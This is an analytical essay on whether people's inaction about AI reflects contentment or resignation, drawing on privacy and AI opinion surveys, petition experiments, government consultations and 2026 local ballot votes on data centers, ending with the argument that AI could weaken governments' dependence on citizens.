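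It remains credible that people sometimes excuse an authority they depend on, and that briefly feeling powerless can push some of them toward approving of it. Disadvantaged people may also defend the system under particular conditions. In *Across borders and time*, a thesis that includes a 42-country comparison, Valdes (2025) found that people's support for the system mostly matched their own or their group's interests. After New Zealand's 2023 election, however, a sense that the system was under threat helped explain why disadvantaged people on the losing side still supported it, and explained this better than optimism about the future did.

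The broader claim that disadvantaged people tend to see their society as more legitimate than others do looks wrong. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that low-status Americans were more likely than high-status ones to notice that the system fell short of its ideals and to want policies to reduce inequality.

Silence among disadvantaged people is therefore poor evidence that they approve. Robb Willer, a researcher on the 2015 paper, told Krakovsky that people deciding whether to confront someone of higher rank probably think first about the consequences.

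### Wanting control over personal data

Online privacy is a closer parallel to AI than a mining valley is, because in both cases a few companies' technology affects almost everyone and each person's choices make little difference to that technology. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) define digital resignation as wanting to control the information that digital companies have about you but feeling unable to. They consider it a rational response and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

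*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper) measured resignation in a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users in early 2015. It counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers can learn about them online and that they had little of it. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measure in 2022 with 2,014 internet users, most of whom answered online.

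| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control | 84% | 91% |
| Say they have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Agree with both, and so count as resigned | 58% | 74% |
| Would agree with both if the two answers were unrelated | 55% | 72% |

The last row is the product of the first two. In 2015, 0.84 × 0.65 is 0.55. The real figures are only slightly higher because almost everyone wants control, so the measure mainly reflects how common both opinions are. The two opinions still tend to go together. The 2015 figures imply that about 69 percent of people who wanted control said they had little of it, compared with about 44 percent of everyone else.

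Part of the increase may come from a change in wording. In 2015 the statement said the respondent had "come to accept" having little control, while the later survey's results list the phrase as "come to believe". Someone who believes she has little control but refuses to accept it would agree only with the later version. People may also answer differently online than they do to an interviewer.

Neither version shows that a person has stopped trying. A campaigner who lobbies for a privacy law wants control and probably thinks she has little of it now, so she would count as resigned. Another statement in the 2022 survey comes closer to describing someone who has given up, but only 46 percent agreed with it: that it "doesn't make a difference" whether one tries to protect one's data.

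### Whether resigned people give up more data

Marketers argue that people hand over their data because they think the benefits are worth it. To test this, Turow and his colleagues asked respondents whether they would let their usual supermarket collect information about them in return for discounts. Their published percentages imply how many resigned and other people accepted:

| | Resigned people who would accept | Other people who would accept |
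|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42% | 44% |
| 2022 | 51% | 34% |

In the 2015 survey, resignation was unrelated to accepting the discount (a correlation of −0.01), while believing that such exchanges are fair was closely related to it (0.56). Turow and colleagues nevertheless stressed that 57 percent of those who took the deal were resigned. That figure means little by itself, because 58 percent of all respondents were.

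The 2022 figures fit their argument better, since resigned people were about 17 points more likely to accept the offer. But the comparison doesn't account for other differences between the groups, and the offer was hypothetical. Together, the two surveys give only weak evidence that resignation leads people to give up their data.

### Inconvenience, ignorance and indifference

Other reasons could also explain why people do little to protect their privacy. In the 2022 survey, 73 percent said they didn't have time to keep up with ways to control their data, 60 percent said they didn't understand how marketers learn about them, and 18 percent said they didn't care what companies learn. Many people gave more than one of these reasons.

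Inconvenience is a serious obstacle. Turow, Hennessy and Draper cite a 2012 estimate that reading every privacy policy a person came across online would take 25 days a year. In terms of the voting equation, C is very high, and few people would make that effort even if they were sure of success. Inconvenience and resignation are hard to separate in a survey, because a person who thinks the effort is futile may say she has no time for it.

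Ignorance is widespread too, but it doesn't seem to produce resignation. The 2022 survey included 17 true-or-false statements about how companies collect data and what the law allows, and 77 percent of respondents got nine or fewer right. The published figures imply that 74 percent of this group were resigned, compared with 77 percent of those who did better. Resignation was also more common among people with higher incomes and among those with more education, rising from 70 percent of people with a high school education or less to 84 percent of those with more than a bachelor's degree. As with turnout in the eurozone crisis, the people best able to understand their situation may be the most aware of how little they can change it.

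Few people seem indifferent to privacy. In 2015, 43 percent accepted the supermarket's offer at first. Acceptance fell to 33 percent when interviewers said the store might learn from their shopping whether they bought low-fat food, to 21 percent when it might learn about their family's health, and to 19 percent when it might infer their race or ethnicity. People who didn't care about privacy would have had no reason to change their minds.

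People who doubt their own control may still want the government to act for them. In a 2022 survey, 79 percent said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal information. Americans with low political efficacy similarly want major reform. But calling for a law in a survey takes little effort, so it doesn't show that people would do anything to get one.

### Rights to see and delete data

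European and Californian law give people the formal right to ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and, in many cases, to ask it to delete that data. As with an equal vote, a cleaner and a government minister have the same rights. These rights give each person some control over her own records but no say in what companies may collect from everyone else.

The number of requests a company receives can't show whether its other customers are satisfied or resigned. If 5 of every 100 customers ask a company to delete their data, the other 95 could include people who trust the company, people who have never heard of the right, people who gave up halfway through the form, and people who assume the company will keep a copy anyway.

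### How to tell contentment from resignation

An observer can learn more by changing one condition at a time and seeing who starts to act. The table applies this method to a woman who has never asked a company to delete her data.

| Why she hasn't asked | What should lead her to ask |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know what the company holds or that she can ask | Showing her the data and explaining the right |
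| Asking takes too long | Letting her do it with one click |
| She fears losing discounts or services | A guarantee that she will keep them |
| She thinks the company will ignore her | Proof that it deleted other people's data |
| She is content or doesn't care | None of these |

Britain's pothole reports are a real example of the fourth row. Residents who saw the council repair the first problem they reported were more likely to report another, which suggests that some of the others stopped reporting because they expected the council to do nothing.

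If nothing in the table leads the woman to act, the observer could offer her a small sum to give up the right altogether. Someone who doesn't care about the right should take the money. If she refuses, she may value the right even though she is content not to use it now. Some Germans, for example, turned down money for their votes but never cast them.

More than one obstacle may apply at once. A one-click form won't persuade someone who also thinks the company will ignore her, so if she doesn't respond to one change, that doesn't prove she is content. The observer would have to try the changes together.

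It is harder to interpret the behavior of someone who has never imagined that things could be different. If power can shape what people think is possible, as Gaventa argues, such a person may sincerely say she is content, even in an anonymous survey. If she joins a protest after organizers arrive, they may have revealed a grievance she already had or persuaded her of a new one. Evidence of what she said in private before they came would help decide between these explanations. For example, if residents of the Clear Fork Valley were complaining about the company at home before anyone came to organize them, they already had a grievance.

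## How people feel and act about AI: surveys and experiments

As with online privacy, most Americans want more control over AI than they think they have. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report on a Pew survey of 5,023 US adults from June 2025. Asked how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives, 57 percent said little or none, 30 percent said some, and 13 percent said quite a bit or a great deal. Sixty-one percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, while 17 percent were comfortable with the amount they had.

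A year earlier, 55 percent had wanted more control. Between the two surveys, the share who weren't sure fell from 26 to 21 percent, while the share who were comfortable fell only from 19 to 17 percent. Most of the increase therefore probably came from people who had been unsure rather than people who had been comfortable.

These answers resemble those researchers use to measure digital resignation. Given the two totals, between 18 percent (57 + 61 − 100) and 57 percent of Americans both want more control over AI and think they have little or none.

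In June 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) found that 53 percent of 3,488 US adults thought they had little or no say over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care. Sixty-three percent wanted more say, and 21 percent were comfortable with the say they had. The 53 percent is lower than the 57 percent in the earlier survey, but 14 percent of people chose "not sure" this time. Among those who gave an opinion, 62 percent said they had little or no say.

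Only 16 percent of these people said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46 percent didn't know, which means many were judging their control over AI use they couldn't see. A patient who doesn't know that AI analyzed her scan can't object, which may be why 72 percent thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell patients when they use AI.

### Personal control and political influence

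Pew's questions are about personal control, which is different from influence over what governments and companies do with AI. A patient who can tell her doctor to turn off an AI note-taker has personal control, but she has no say in which AI systems the hospital buys. An official who writes the rules for AI in hospitals has a lot of political influence, but she may be unable to stop a bank from using AI to assess her loan application.

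The healthcare survey gives a hint that people's answers about AI and about government can differ. In that survey, 60 percent of White adults said they had little or no say over AI in their care, compared with 43 percent of Black adults. On the older questions about whether officials listen, Black adults used to be more likely than White adults to say that officials don't, but that gap has since disappeared.

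People can also exercise personal control by avoiding AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42 percent of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Someone who stops using a chatbot protects her own data, but her employer can still use AI to sort job applications. If millions of customers leave a company over the same concerns, it may change its product, but they would have influence as customers, not as citizens with an equal say.

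Some British surveys come closer to measuring external efficacy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites figures showing that 89 percent of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 84 percent worry that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 UK adults, quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

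### AI in tax offices, welfare offices and courts

When governments use AI, personal control and political influence overlap, because citizens are both customers and voters. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 British adults to imagine how their country handles tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each task, participants read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. They then rated two statements about losing control, one of which was "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

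| Description | Sense of lost control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials do most of the work, slowly and with some mistakes | 4.14 |
| AI does routine work faster and more cheaply | about 4.5 |
| The same benefits, but the state can no longer manage without AI | 5.43 |
| The same benefits, but people can hardly challenge AI's decisions | 5.36 |
| The same benefits, but nobody can see how AI decides | 5.43 |

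In the tax version of the third description, the tax office has laid off so many auditors that nobody left can find the cause of the AI's errors. In the fourth, AI also handles the first review of any objection, and a citizen has to go to court to get a human to look at her case. In the fifth, the manufacturer refuses to explain what rules the system follows.

The second description, which mentions only benefits, raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but people also felt less in control.

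After people read about one of the three problems, their trust fell below its level under human officials. The share who scored above the midpoint of the scale for lost control rose from 45 percent under human officials to 82 percent when the state depended on AI. In each of the three conditions, about two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

Dependence on AI affects what de Moor called the output side of external efficacy. The tax office in the story might listen carefully to complaints about its AI but still be unable to correct the AI.

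The wording partly explains the large effects. The tax version of the fourth description, for example, says that an "anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions. A participant who then agrees that anonymous forces make decisions about her life may only be showing that she understood the story.

The experiment also had no description of human officials with the same problems. A tax office that never explains its decisions, and that people can challenge only through an expensive lawsuit, might make citizens feel powerless even without computers. The smaller increase of 0.36 points between the first two descriptions is a better estimate of how AI itself affects people's sense of control, but it is still rough, because the descriptions also differ in how fast and accurate the service is.

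Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI in government could fail because of its early success. Faster tax refunds would win public support and lead governments to use AI more widely, and people would notice the problems only later, when it was hard to go back. The experiment's results fit this account, but it tested reactions to a few paragraphs about an imaginary system, and people who receive a real refund in two days may never think about who checked it.

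### Expecting AI to take jobs

People may also lose faith in politics because they expect AI to destroy jobs. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, began with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the answers date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. On a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, the average answer was 3.16, which is only slightly pessimistic.

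People who thought AI replaces workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. This was true even among people with similar backgrounds, political views and attitudes to technology.

To test cause and effect, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI causes either net job losses or net job gains. In both countries, those who read about losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

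The comparison is between a pessimistic forecast and an optimistic one, so it doesn't show which of them changed people's minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that willingness to engage is normally 50 out of 100. A gap of 5 points would appear if the pessimistic forecast lowered it to 45 and the optimistic one had no effect, or if the optimistic forecast raised it to 55 and the pessimistic one had no effect. Only the first case would mean that fear of losing jobs puts people off politics.

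*Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, from the University of Vienna, notes that the study did not examine the psychological mechanism behind this effect. Feeling powerless is one possibility. A woman who thinks companies will replace her whatever the government does has little reason to join a debate about AI policy. Alternatively, she might blame the government for failing to protect workers, or a gloomy story might make her rate everything a little lower, including democracy.

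A further experiment could help separate these explanations. Some participants would read that AI will replace many workers, and others would read the same forecast plus a paragraph on how past governments slowed or taxed similar changes. If powerlessness explains the result, the extra paragraph should make people more willing to engage, despite the equally bleak forecast. Granulo recommends telling the public that democratic choices can shape AI's effect on jobs, but an experiment that compares two forecasts can't show whether this would work.

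Pessimism about jobs does not seem to stop people from wanting political action. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the 37.5 percent of respondents who thought AI would harm the economy in several ways, such as by lowering wages and employment, tended to favor taxing and regulating AI. But people can want the government to act while being unwilling to do anything themselves, possibly because they are resigned and think nothing they do will help.

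### Promising to sign a petition and signing it

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured both what people wanted and how they acted. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants first read a statement about AI and automation by one of three imaginary politicians. The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and promised to support the technology, while the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers. The third said the future was uncertain and promised to do both.

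All participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. Among people who had read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those figures.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
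|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want political action but less likely to say they would sign any petition. Most of this drop came from people who had no clear opinion about AI beforehand. Hearing that the effects are uncertain may have made them less sure which petition to support. They might also have felt less need to sign after reading that a politician was already planning to act.

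These results are hard to reconcile with those of Granulo and colleagues, because the pessimistic statement had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic one reduced it. People may respond differently because signing a petition is a smaller and more specific commitment than engaging with future AI developments. The pessimistic politician also offered a remedy, which could have kept readers from feeling that nothing would help, but the researchers didn't measure how influential participants felt.

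About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed it on Change.org.

This gap has several ordinary explanations. Saying yes in a survey takes no effort, but signing meant following a link to another website, and the polling company allowed that link only at the end of the survey. The petitions may also have looked hopeless. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each one so that nobody would worry about being identified, but a petition with a few dozen names seems unlikely to change a national law.

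In the voting equation, the extra effort raises C and a hopeless-looking petition lowers p. The study can't show how much each contributed, but an experiment could separate them by randomly varying how many signatures people see and how many clicks it takes to sign. If people promised to sign but then decided it was pointless, more of them should follow through when the petition already has 100,000 names. A large count could also discourage people from signing, since some students in Hong Kong were less likely to march when they expected a bigger crowd.

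How much people cared may also have affected whether those willing to sign a petition did so. Among participants who read no statement, about a quarter of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12 percent of the actual signatures, compared with 52 percent for the balanced petition and 36 percent for the pessimistic one. People who expect AI to turn out well may like a petition in its favor but see little need for it.

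Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so the table shows changes only in what people said they would do. The effect on actual signatures would have been hard to detect anyway. If one in 14 people who say they will sign does so, a 3-point fall in stated willingness lowers the share who sign by about 0.2 points, or roughly six signatures in a group of 2,700.

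The statements also had no lasting effect on policy preferences. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. About half of the participants said they had become or would become politically active on AI and automation, but for most of them this meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

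### The harms that lead people to act

In a British experiment, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies social movements, ran this randomized trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. It tested 11 arguments about harm from AI, as the lab explains in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. The LessWrong essay gives scores for how willing people were to act after reading about some of these harms:

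- damage to the environment: 100
- job losses: 58
- harm to relationships: 38
- human extinction: 14

The scores seem to be relative to the most effective argument, since the top score is exactly 100. They rank the arguments, but a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act.

The share who signed was more than eight times as high as in Battiston and colleagues' study. Timing may explain part of the difference, because AI was a much more prominent subject in 2026 than in 2024. The British participants had also just read about a specific harm, and they could sign a petition that simply called for regulation. British people in 2026 probably did not feel eight times as influential as Americans, Germans and Italians had less than two years earlier. How often people sign petitions evidently depends heavily on how they are asked, so a low rate is weak evidence of powerlessness.

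*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them. Extinction came last, as in the previous study, but the two studies' results on jobs differed. This may be because they used different messages, since a vivid story about job losses may work better than a dull one about water use.

Extinction may rank low because it makes people feel powerless, since a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to rescue and no obvious part for an ordinary person to play. People may also think extinction is unlikely or far off. The British trial linked action to harms that are already happening, which fits this second explanation at least as well as the first. Some harms are also easier to fight than others. Residents can ask their council to refuse permission for a data center, but it is much less clear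 whom they should approach about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

To test whether powerlessness is the reason, researchers could give everyone the same warning about extinction and tell only some of them about a bill that would reduce the risk but is a few votes short of passing. If hearing about the bill made people much more willing to act, the original warning probably failed because people saw nothing useful to do. If it made no difference, people probably didn't believe the warning or didn't think it was urgent.

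Social Change Lab also found that anger was more closely linked to action than any other emotion, including fear and anxiety. The finding matches the research on threats to voting rights and has the same weakness, which is that the researchers did not randomly assign anger. Someone who already campaigns against technology companies is likely to be angrier about a new data center and more willing to sign a petition against it.

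### Concern about AI and voting

In the 2025 Pew survey, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Fifty-seven percent rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 percent rated its benefits as high.

A voter can worry about AI and still choose a candidate because of food prices. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier research in which promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation and AI than when it was companies moving jobs abroad.

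Voters can also choose only among the positions that parties offer. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation featured little in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe and the United States. If two candidates would do the same thing about AI, a voter's views on AI give her no reason to prefer either, so AI adds nothing to B in the voting equation, however worried she is. Parties may then conclude from her vote that she doesn't care about AI and continue to ignore it. Battiston and colleagues warn that this could discourage people from taking part in politics at all.

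In Britain, concern about AI may already be connected to how people vote. *UK AI Compass*, an online version of the British report, finds that the governing Labour Party has lost more than half of its voters, and that those leaving are the most worried about AI. Those who have stopped trusting anyone in power to act tend to move to Reform, a right-wing populist party, while those who think the system can still be fixed tend to move to the Greens. Other issues could explain both the worry and the change of party, and the report says AI doesn't fully explain the shift. The comparison also covers only people who chose a new party, so it leaves out former Labour voters who lost faith in politics and stopped voting.

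## Public consultations and local ballots on AI

Petitions about AI and comments requested by governments don't oblige anyone to change anything. Some American towns have gone further and let residents vote on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

### Calls for public comment

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three government consultations. Australia asked how to support responsible AI, and Colombia asked for views on a plan for adopting AI ethically. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about open models, which anyone can download and modify.

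| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Residents per response | about 52,000 | about 1 million | about 700,000 |
| Time allowed | nine weeks | five weeks | nine days |
| Largest group | individuals (36% of published responses) | individuals (74%) | academics (58%) |

Most people had probably never heard of the consultations, so the small number of responses doesn't necessarily show resignation. The NTIA publicized its call mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the government's official journal. Colombia's ministry didn't attach the draft plan to its announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. People who heard about the American consultation faced 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, so C, the effort term in the voting equation, was high.

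Australia made more effort, holding roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. During the consultation, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had used an automated system to demand welfare repayments unlawfully. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment.

### What officials did with the comments

The head of the NTIA said the agency had "listened to concerns" but didn't say which ones. The agency's final report advised against restricting open models for the time being. Many anonymous commenters had argued for open models and got roughly what they wanted, but the report didn't explain whether their comments had made any difference.

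Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analyzed the responses and used some of them. Six days is enough time to read 73 responses, but the final plan kept the draft's structure and content and listed no changes.

Australia published a reply about five months after its consultation. The reply summarized the comments and responded to particular suggestions, including one from an anonymous individual. It also announced a temporary expert group to advise on AI rules, a decision officials linked to the comments.

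Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed policy in response. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which set up an advisory group, though the group lasted only until September 2024 and the government might have created it anyway.

People elsewhere don't expect much from consultations either. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, in which an average of only 32 percent of respondents thought their government was likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. If governments published a reply to each main argument, participants could at least see whether anyone had considered theirs.

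### The data center votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won 40 of them, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

Other counts are higher, partly because it isn't obvious which measures to include. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) covers advisory questions and votes on agreements with developers as well as bans. It listed 47 measures, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026).

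Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), so many of the votes took place where opposition was already organized. That makes it less surprising that opponents won nearly every vote. Some of the results also aren't independent of each other. Wilmington, Ohio, asked voters to rezone four pieces of land for data centers, and about 80 percent rejected each one.

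Opposition was common outside these towns too. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 percent of people in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new data centers. An ordinary cross-section of Ohio voters would therefore have produced large majorities against data centers, even if the issue had brought no additional voters to the polls.

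### Two bans in Ohio

In November 2025, officials in the western Ohio city of Piqua approved a data center for Meta. A year later, residents voted by 2 to 1 to ban data centers within the city limits. They also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving the project.

In Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people, Smartland Energy wanted to build a gas power plant and sell the electricity to a data center next door. About 77 percent of voters approved a ban. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organize the petition for the vote, said a new soybean plant was already straining local infrastructure. She said she didn't oppose AI but thought tax breaks and a lack of local input favored technology companies, The VW Independent reports.

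Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that residents almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Voters elsewhere worried about water, noise and air pollution.

Huffman's complaint about local input suggests low external efficacy, but a binding ballot measure lets residents bypass officials who ignore them. Someone who is sure the council will never listen to her can still expect a ban passed by ballot to work. The usual survey questions about whether officials care may therefore be poor predictors of who votes on a ban.

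### Harwood's vote against more review

The city council of Harwood, North Dakota, approved a data center for Applied Digital in September 2025, a month after the project became public. Residents who felt blindsided then proposed that all large developments face new requirements, including an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written reasons for approval.

The measure lost by 325 votes to 105. It would not have affected the existing data center project, so supporting it would not have changed anything voters disliked about that project. The mayor and the regional chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and the mayor argued that the new requirements would be too expensive for such a small city. The chamber and some residents paid for mailers against it. Michael Swartz, a supporter, complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome,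 according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

Turnout appears to have been high. Minot Daily News reports 430 ballots and a population of about 819, while The VW Independent gives a population of 940. If a quarter of residents are too young to vote, turnout was between 61 and 70 percent, compared with 49 percent nationally.

People in Harwood therefore used a binding local vote to turn down a larger say in future projects. They may still have valued having a say, but thought that electing the council gave them enough influence or that a public hearing wasn't worth the cost of the review. Either way, high turnout on a measure about public input isn't evidence that people want more of it.

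### How binding the results are

Some of the measures, such as the advisory questions put to voters in Illinois, had no legal force, so officials may ignore them just as they may ignore comments in a consultation. Others were temporary, including three six-month pauses in Maine.

The Ohio bans are stronger because they changed city charters, which a council can't simply repeal. But a ban may come too late to stop a project that already has permits. In Trenton, a ban blocked the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center but left the fate of another data center, already under construction, unclear (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton votes to ban data centers*).

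A state can also overrule a city. Ohio's constitution does not allow local regulations that conflict with the state's general laws, and in 2015 the state's supreme court ruled that the city of Munroe Falls could not use its ordinances to block an oil and gas well that the state had permitted. If Ohio's legislature passed a general law on where companies may build data centers, the local bans might become unenforceable.

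Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the local bans, is trying to protect them by putting a statewide limit in the constitution. The amendment would prohibit data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, roughly as much as 20,000 homes. It missed the 2026 ballot, and organizers now hope for 2027. Record turnout in 2026 has made their task harder, as Kasler (2026) reports in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. An amendment needs signatures equal to a tenth of the votes in the last election for governor, so higher turnout means more signatures to collect.

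Developers can sometimes get around a ban by building just outside the city limits. Smartland said it respected the vote in Upper Sandusky but did not rule out further news about the project.

### Whether a local and decisive vote explains participation

Far more people voted on data centers than commented on AI policy, perhaps because people take part when their say is local and decisive. The size of each person's share can't explain the difference, since an American who commented on open models supplied one of 326 responses, a larger share than one of Harwood's 430 votes. But the town's votes settled the matter, while the comments only advised officials.

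Being decisive for the town is different from being decisive for each voter. Suppose a woman is one of 430 voters and the rest are evenly divided. The chance that her ballot changes the result, p, is then about 1 in 50. If she expects a data center to add $200 a year to her electricity bill for ten years, the expected benefit of voting against it, pB, is:

0.02 × $2,000 = $40

That would be a good reason to spend ten minutes voting. But if three-quarters of the town agree on the issue, as in Harwood, p is practically zero and so is pB. Most of the Ohio votes were landslides too. Residents who expected a landslide must have voted for some other reason, such as duty, a wish to stand with their neighbors or the other races on the ballot.

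The other races on the ballot are the biggest problem for that conclusion. Ohio was also electing a governor and a senator, and Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that voters had many other concerns, from grocery prices to corruption. Someone already filling out a ballot can answer one more question in a few seconds, while answering the NTIA's questions could take an evening.

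The prospect of personal harm could also explain the interest in data centers. A new data center nearby affects a resident's water, views and possibly her electricity bill, while the effects of open models are hard to picture. The Australian response fits this explanation, since Robodebt had shown people how an automated system could harm them. People might therefore answer an advisory question about a nearby data center as readily as a binding one.

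Finally, organizers made many of the votes possible. Conserve Ohio supported measures in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Huffman told The VW Independent that people in Upper Sandusky already knew about the issue and that the main challenge was reaching them in time to collect signatures. Organizing there seems to have turned existing concern into a vote. Without the petition there would have been no vote on a ban, so the people who collected signatures did much more than use an existing right.

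### Data that would separate the explanations

Election offices could publish how many voters skipped the data center question. Suppose 3,000 people vote in a town, 2,910 of them answer the question about data centers and 2,550 answer one about a school tax. Then 3 percent skipped the data center question and 15 percent skipped the school tax question, so these voters apparently cared more about data centers.

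We can't work out from Harwood's published figures how many voters skipped the question. The reported number of ballots, 430, is the sum of the votes for and against the measure, so either nobody skipped the question or, more likely, the figure leaves out anyone who did.

Even if few voters skipped the measure, that would not show that it brought anyone to the polls. To test that, researchers could compare the change in turnout between the 2022 and 2026 midterms in towns with a measure and in similar towns without one, much as the Danish study compared merged and unchanged municipalities. With so few towns, though, a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

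Piqua offers a more direct test. According to *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute* (Mobley, 2026), residents had to take an extra step to vote in the special election on the recall. The data center ban appears to have been part of the same election. A photograph in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026) shows people lined up at a separate check-in. Comparing how many people took this step with how many voted in the general election would show how many were willing to make a small extra effort, but it couldn't separate interest in data centers from interest in the recall.

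By August 11, 2026, voters had decided four local measures on data centers and favored limits in each (Ballotpedia, 2026), so data center opponents didn't need the large November electorate to win. If turnout in those elections was well above normal for the time of year, that would be better evidence that the issue itself draws people to vote.

Researchers could test whether a decisive vote matters by comparing how many people skip binding and advisory questions in places with similar projects. To test whether personal burdens matter, they could compare neighborhoods near a proposed site with those farther away, though organizers probably knock on more doors near the site. Comparing measures that began as petitions with those that councils put on the ballot, such as Wilmington's, would help show how much difference organizing makes.

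### Influence over buildings and influence over AI

Blocking a data center doesn't give residents a say in what AI systems can do, how companies test them or who may use them. A company that can't build in Upper Sandusky can train the same model on computers in another state. The ban may not keep residents' electricity bills from rising, because utilities often spread the cost of new power plants and lines across a whole region. The ban does more to prevent noise and heavy local water use.

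If enough places refused data centers, computing power could become scarcer and AI development could slow. Ohio already had 125 local pauses on data centers before the November votes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). But slowing development is a crude form of influence, since it affects medical models and surveillance systems alike.

The NTIA's consultation dealt much more directly with how companies develop AI, since it was about whether they should be free to release models that anyone can modify. The public had no power over the answer, whereas residents of Piqua and Upper Sandusky had real power, but only over what companies could build in their cities.

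The industry's response also focused on the data center buildings. The day after the election, the trade group Infrastructure for America announced that its members would operate openly, invest in local communities and avoid draining local power and water supplies. The pledge addressed many of the residents' complaints but gave residents no influence over the AI the data centers would run.

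## How unused rights could contribute to gradual disempowerment

Residents of Ohio towns could block data centers because companies needed somewhere to build them. Governments have also needed their citizens' work, taxes and cooperation with the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why governments respond to people, and that AI could weaken it while elections continue as usual.

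If this argument is right, people could lose influence without losing any rights. They might then stop using those rights and could become even easier to ignore as a result.

### Why governments have needed their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep a government in line with their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting or protesting. The other comes from the state's dependence on them, since it can't function unless people work, pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly follow the rules voluntarily. The paper cites Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. A state that wants skilled workers and loyal soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

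Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $70 billion from taxes on workers. A policy that put a tenth of those workers out of work would cost the government about $7 billion a year. If AI did most of the work, and taxes on AI profits supplied $90 billion and taxes on workers the other $10 billion, the same policy would cost about $1 billion. Every citizen would still have one vote, but the government would lose much less revenue by harming them.

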